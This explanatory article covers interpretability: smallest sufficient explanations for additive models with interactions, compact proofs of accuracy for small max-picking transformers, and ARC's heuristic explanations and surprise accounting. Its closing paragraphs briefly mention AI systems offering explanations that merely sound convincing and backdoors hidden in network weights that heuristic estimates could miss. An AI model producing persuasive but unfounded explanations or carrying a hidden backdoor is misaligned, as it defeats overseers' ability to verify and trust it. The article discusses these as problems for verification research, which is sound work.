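The main drawback of an additive model is that it cannot represent interactions, such as a drug that is dangerous only for older patients. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* shows that allowing interactions between even a small, fixed number of features makes finding the smallest explanations as hard as it is for general networks. The paper offers two ways to avoid this difficulty.

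One option is to require a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which a free feature may take a different value in each term. Suppose x2 appears in two terms. If x2 = 0, the terms contribute −2 and 3, and if x2 = 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The score is 1 either way, so x2 can safely vary. The stronger test also allows x2 = 0 in the first term and x2 = 1 in the second, which gives −4, so x2 must stay fixed. Explanations that pass this test are always sufficient, but they may be larger than necessary.

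The other approach is to limit interactions to small, separate groups of features and treat each group as one term. This gives explanations with the fewest possible features. On the loan data, they contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% or more for the deletion algorithm, and took about a quarter of the time to compute. In a test on bike rentals, allowing interactions between up to four features instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but made the explanations much harder to compute.

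### Shorter proofs through understanding

Working out what an ordinary network does can still reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers with one layer and one attention head. Each transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They aimed to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences.

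Running the model on every sequence is a valid proof and takes about a minute, but each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by 64. In his interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross estimates that checking every sequence of 20 numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

Gross and colleagues therefore studied the weights first. They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and then copies the number it attends to most. They used this knowledge to different degrees in 102 proof strategies, which they applied to 151 separately trained models. Each proof combines a program that computes an accuracy limit from the weights with a mathematical argument that the limit is correct for any weights. The number of arithmetic operations in the program serves as the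 length of the proof:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first. It relies on attention computing a weighted average. If the model is correct on certain simple sequences, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is therefore also correct on sequences that mix them.

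The last two rows differ in how they handle a variable that two parts of the model share. Bounding the parts separately lets the variable take a different value in each, as in the stronger kind of sufficiency for additive models. Gross and colleagues knew that one part depends mostly on the shared variable, so they moved that part's average effect into the other part before computing the bounds. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

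Shorter proofs generally left fewer aspects of the model unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that matched the researchers' simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, measuring its correctness by the guaranteed accuracy and its simplicity by the length of the proof. However, the evidence comes from one toy task, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights.

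They also ran into a problem that may get worse in larger models. After they had accounted for the main mechanism, small, apparently random numbers remained in the weights. These have almost no effect in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. If a hundred terms are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum is typically around 0.1, but the worst case is 1. The gap grows when such errors pass through several matrices. In one attempt, the proven bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

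### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that the standard of proof is too strict. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that play no role in its behaviour. Proving that there is no hidden pattern is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although there is no known reason why it shouldn't.

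ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which are based on assuming no further structure until someone points it out. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives an estimate that each digit appears one tenth of the time, and anyone who finds a pattern can correct that estimate. ARC applied the same approach to the transformers that pick the largest number. It estimated the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its figures were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits were.

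Without a proof, there has to be another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC suggests adding up two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its example is a logical circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs is a separate 1-bit surprise, for a total of 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an "or", which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true. Stating this takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. The best explanation here is also a proof, but it doesn't have to be.

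Gross is more optimistic about proofs. He told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling them up, though he agreed that random-looking numbers are among the biggest problems. One idea is to retrain networks so that weights with no function shrink towards zero. Another is to rearrange a network so that parts which avoid interfering with each other by chance would avoid it for a systematic reason, making the lack of interference easier to prove. Both would change the network, so the proof would apply to the new version.

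He also sees a use for proofs even if they never scale to the largest models. People may find it hard to judge whether an AI system's explanation of a network is any good. A short proof with a tight bound is a target the system can't meet just by sounding convincing.

The two approaches may be compatible. Gross suggests proving what one can about the structured parts of a network and using sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest. The combined result would no longer rule out every exception. This matters most when someone may have hidden a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor would violate the assumption that there is no further structure. ARC hopes to address this by building the explanation during training, so that the explanation also captures any backdoor the network learns. ARC was still designing the algorithms when it made this proposal.
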